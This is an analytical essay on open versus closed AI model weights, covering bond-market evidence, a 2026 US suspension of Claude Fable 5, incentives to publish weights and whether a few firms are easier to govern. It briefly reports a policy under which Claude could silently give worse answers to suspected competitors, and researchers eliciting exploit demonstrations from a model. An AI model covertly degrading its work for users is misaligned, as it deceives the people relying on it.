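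Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around releases of open ones. The difference was statistically significant (p below 0.01), but the rise around open releases was less certain (p between 0.04 and 0.08). Neither a model's benchmark score nor its distance from the frontier explained the pattern. Among open models, whether the developer was Chinese did not explain it either.

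One possible explanation supports the advocates. Open models let many kinds of firms invest in AI, for example by adapting a model or building computer clusters. If those firms borrow to do it, yields rise. But long-term yields can also rise because investors expect faster growth, or think a catastrophe is more likely and see less point in saving. Björkegren doesn't choose between these explanations. Part of the change also reflects expected inflation, since the difference was only 0.15 to 0.18 points for inflation-protected bonds.

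The timing is a serious weakness. Each release has a window of 31 trading days, so the 23 open releases alone account for 713 days, or nearly three years of trading, which is about as long as the whole period studied. The windows overlap heavily, so the method has to divide the same day's movement among several releases. Björkegren allows for the overlap, but only by assuming that the effects of different releases add together. The results also depend on release dates being unrelated to other news that moves bonds.

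Share prices would be a more direct test, because a threat to the large technology companies should lower their value. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon fell around open releases relative to closed ones. When Björkegren included 2025, the difference for Google and Amazon became slightly positive, and many of the results were not statistically significant. The bond data suggest that investors care whether a new model is open, but they provide very little evidence about whether open models take power away from anyone.

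### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

On the evening of 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic received an export-control order from the US government. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the order came from the Commerce Department. It required Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5, including US residents and Anthropic's own employees. The company disabled both models for every customer that day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

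Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

For advocates of open weights, this is a clear example of what customers risk by depending on a closed model. People who had built products on Fable 5 lost it within hours because of a dispute between Anthropic and the government. Neither could have switched off a copy running on a customer's own machines. The case may not be isolated. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

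Still, Anthropic's other models remained available, and customers could turn to other closed developers. Open weights also protect people less if they rent the computers that run the model, because a government could order cloud companies to stop hosting it.

A developer can also reduce access without switching anything off. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, describes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen Claude's answers when users seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic reversed it after researchers complained. Customers know when their access is suspended, but they might never notice worse answers. A developer can't make such changes to weights that someone has already downloaded.

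### What stays with the large firms

In *Open (for Business)*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) object that people use the word "open" loosely, and often as marketing. They developed the criticism in a 2024 *Nature* article, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They mainly argue that even when weights are published, large firms still have most of the computing power, data and means of reaching customers that an AI business needs.

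The evidence largely supports them. Brookings estimates that three companies control about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing. Those companies can profit from open models they didn't develop, as Microsoft, Amazon and Google hoped to do with Kimi K3. In Nagle and Yue's data, every heavily used model, open or closed, came from a company rather than a university, charity or group of volunteers.

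Competition between hosts still has benefits despite this criticism. Some of the companies selling access to open models, such as Groq and Together AI, are much smaller than the largest cloud providers. Chatham House argued in a 2024 essay that small firms can also afford to fine-tune an existing model, even though training a new one is prohibitively expensive. Open weights therefore spread the ability to run and adapt models more widely than the ability to make them.

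The best open models also come from a few companies, most of them Chinese. A European company that replaces Claude with GLM depends on a Chinese developer instead of an American one. It can keep the GLM model it has, but it relies on Z.ai for the next one. That reliance matters because, at the frontier's recent pace, a model that never improves falls about 7 ECI points further behind every six months.

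Some open developers may depend on closed ones through distillation. If their models get much of their ability from the outputs of Claude or GPT, these developers can follow the frontier cheaply but will struggle to overtake it, and closed developers can slow them down by blocking the practice. Du attributes a 63-fold difference in training costs between American and Chinese firms to better model design, because the price of computation did not differ significantly between them. Distillation could also have contributed, since it too would let a developer train a model with less computation. There is no good public estimate of how much it contributes.

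### Whether developers will keep releasing weights

Several developers have stopped releasing the weights of their best models. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-1, its first language model, but kept GPT-3 closed. Mistral began by releasing open-weight models in 2023 but withheld the weights of Mistral Large less than a year later. Meta, whose Llama models had been the best-known open-weight family, kept its flagship model closed in 2026.

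Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, try to explain why companies publish weights. They used data from Hugging Face to build a model in which developers decide how open to be and other companies then choose which AI model to build on. They estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. On their account, developers accept the loss because they can learn from how others adapt and use the published model, then make their next model better and attract more users.

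This explanation is plausible, but the long-term benefit is partly an inference. Jamison and Yu assume that developers choose the level of openness that pays best over time, so future gains must make up for any short-term shortfall. A company that published weights for prestige or to please its government would look much the same in their calculation as one seeking future gains.

They also cite research by Habibi (2025), who found that companies may have less reason to publish a model the closer it gets to the frontier. A developer with a weaker model can attract attention by publishing it, while one with a leading model can charge for access. If that is right, the supply of open models is least dependable when they would most threaten the leading firms. Moonshot and Z.ai were still publishing strong models in 2026, so this incentive has not yet led every developer to keep its strong models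 closed.

### Are a few closed firms easier to govern?

Some people think concentration helps safety because a government can regulate a few large companies more easily than thousands of people with copies of a model. Chatham House, which opposes this strategy, quotes the law professor Frank Pasquale, who describes it as accepting "digital gigantism" and then regulating it. Supporters would license AI developers or work closely with the largest ones. Björkegren recounts that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever go further and oppose releasing powerful models openly.

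A small number of developers should also find it easier to agree to slow down. Suppose each developer has a 95 per cent chance of keeping to an agreed pause, regardless of what the others do. The chance that all of them keep to it is 86 per cent with three developers, but only 36 per cent with 20. In practice the choices would affect one another, since a developer that suspects a rival of cheating has more reason to cheat.

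The Fable 5 suspension is the best recent evidence that a government can control a closed model. A single order made the model unavailable worldwide within hours. Before the model returned, Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks more than 99 per cent of attempts to use the technique that prompted the order. Neither measure would have worked on downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

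The suspension may not have made anyone safer. The government ordered it after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could do the same, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, attackers could still get almost all of the same abilities elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the episode still suggests that control over a few firms is less effective when similar abilities are available outside them.

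A government that can easily control a company may still make poor decisions about what to order it to do. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. It supports giving the government legal power to block unsafe models through a transparent process based on technical facts.

The effect of a pause by closed developers alone would also depend on how open developers make progress. If they can advance independently, a six-month pause would let them close most or all of a lag of about six months. If they rely heavily on distillation, they would slow down too once they had learned what they could from the existing closed models. The lack of evidence about distillation therefore matters to anyone planning a slowdown.

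Konwinski, Chatham House and Brookings all see concentrated power as a danger in itself. Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but thinks it is wrong for a few private companies to decide who may work at the frontier. He argues that safety depends on many capable people being free to find mistakes. Chatham House warns that licensing could entrench the largest developers, because they can most easily afford to comply. Its essay also calls most fears about AI exaggerated, but it was written before AI models had the hacking abilities seen in 2026.

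The commitments Anthropic made when Fable 5 returned show how a government can come to depend on a company it regulates. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside official evaluators, computing power for government tests, and evaluation tools that officials could use across the industry. This help could improve oversight, but inspectors would then get some of their expertise, equipment and methods from a company they inspect. A developer can also withhold voluntary help, as the UK found when AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its release.

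Open weights reduce this dependence a little, because government researchers can use them to develop tests and train staff without asking a company's permission.

Konwinski proposes a research commons rather than openness at all costs. Universities, companies and public bodies would share frontier-scale computers and give independent scientists access to the best models. He concedes that the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets. It could still give governments a source of expertise independent of the firms they regulate, though its researchers would need those firms' cooperation, or a law requiring access, to study models that only the firms have.
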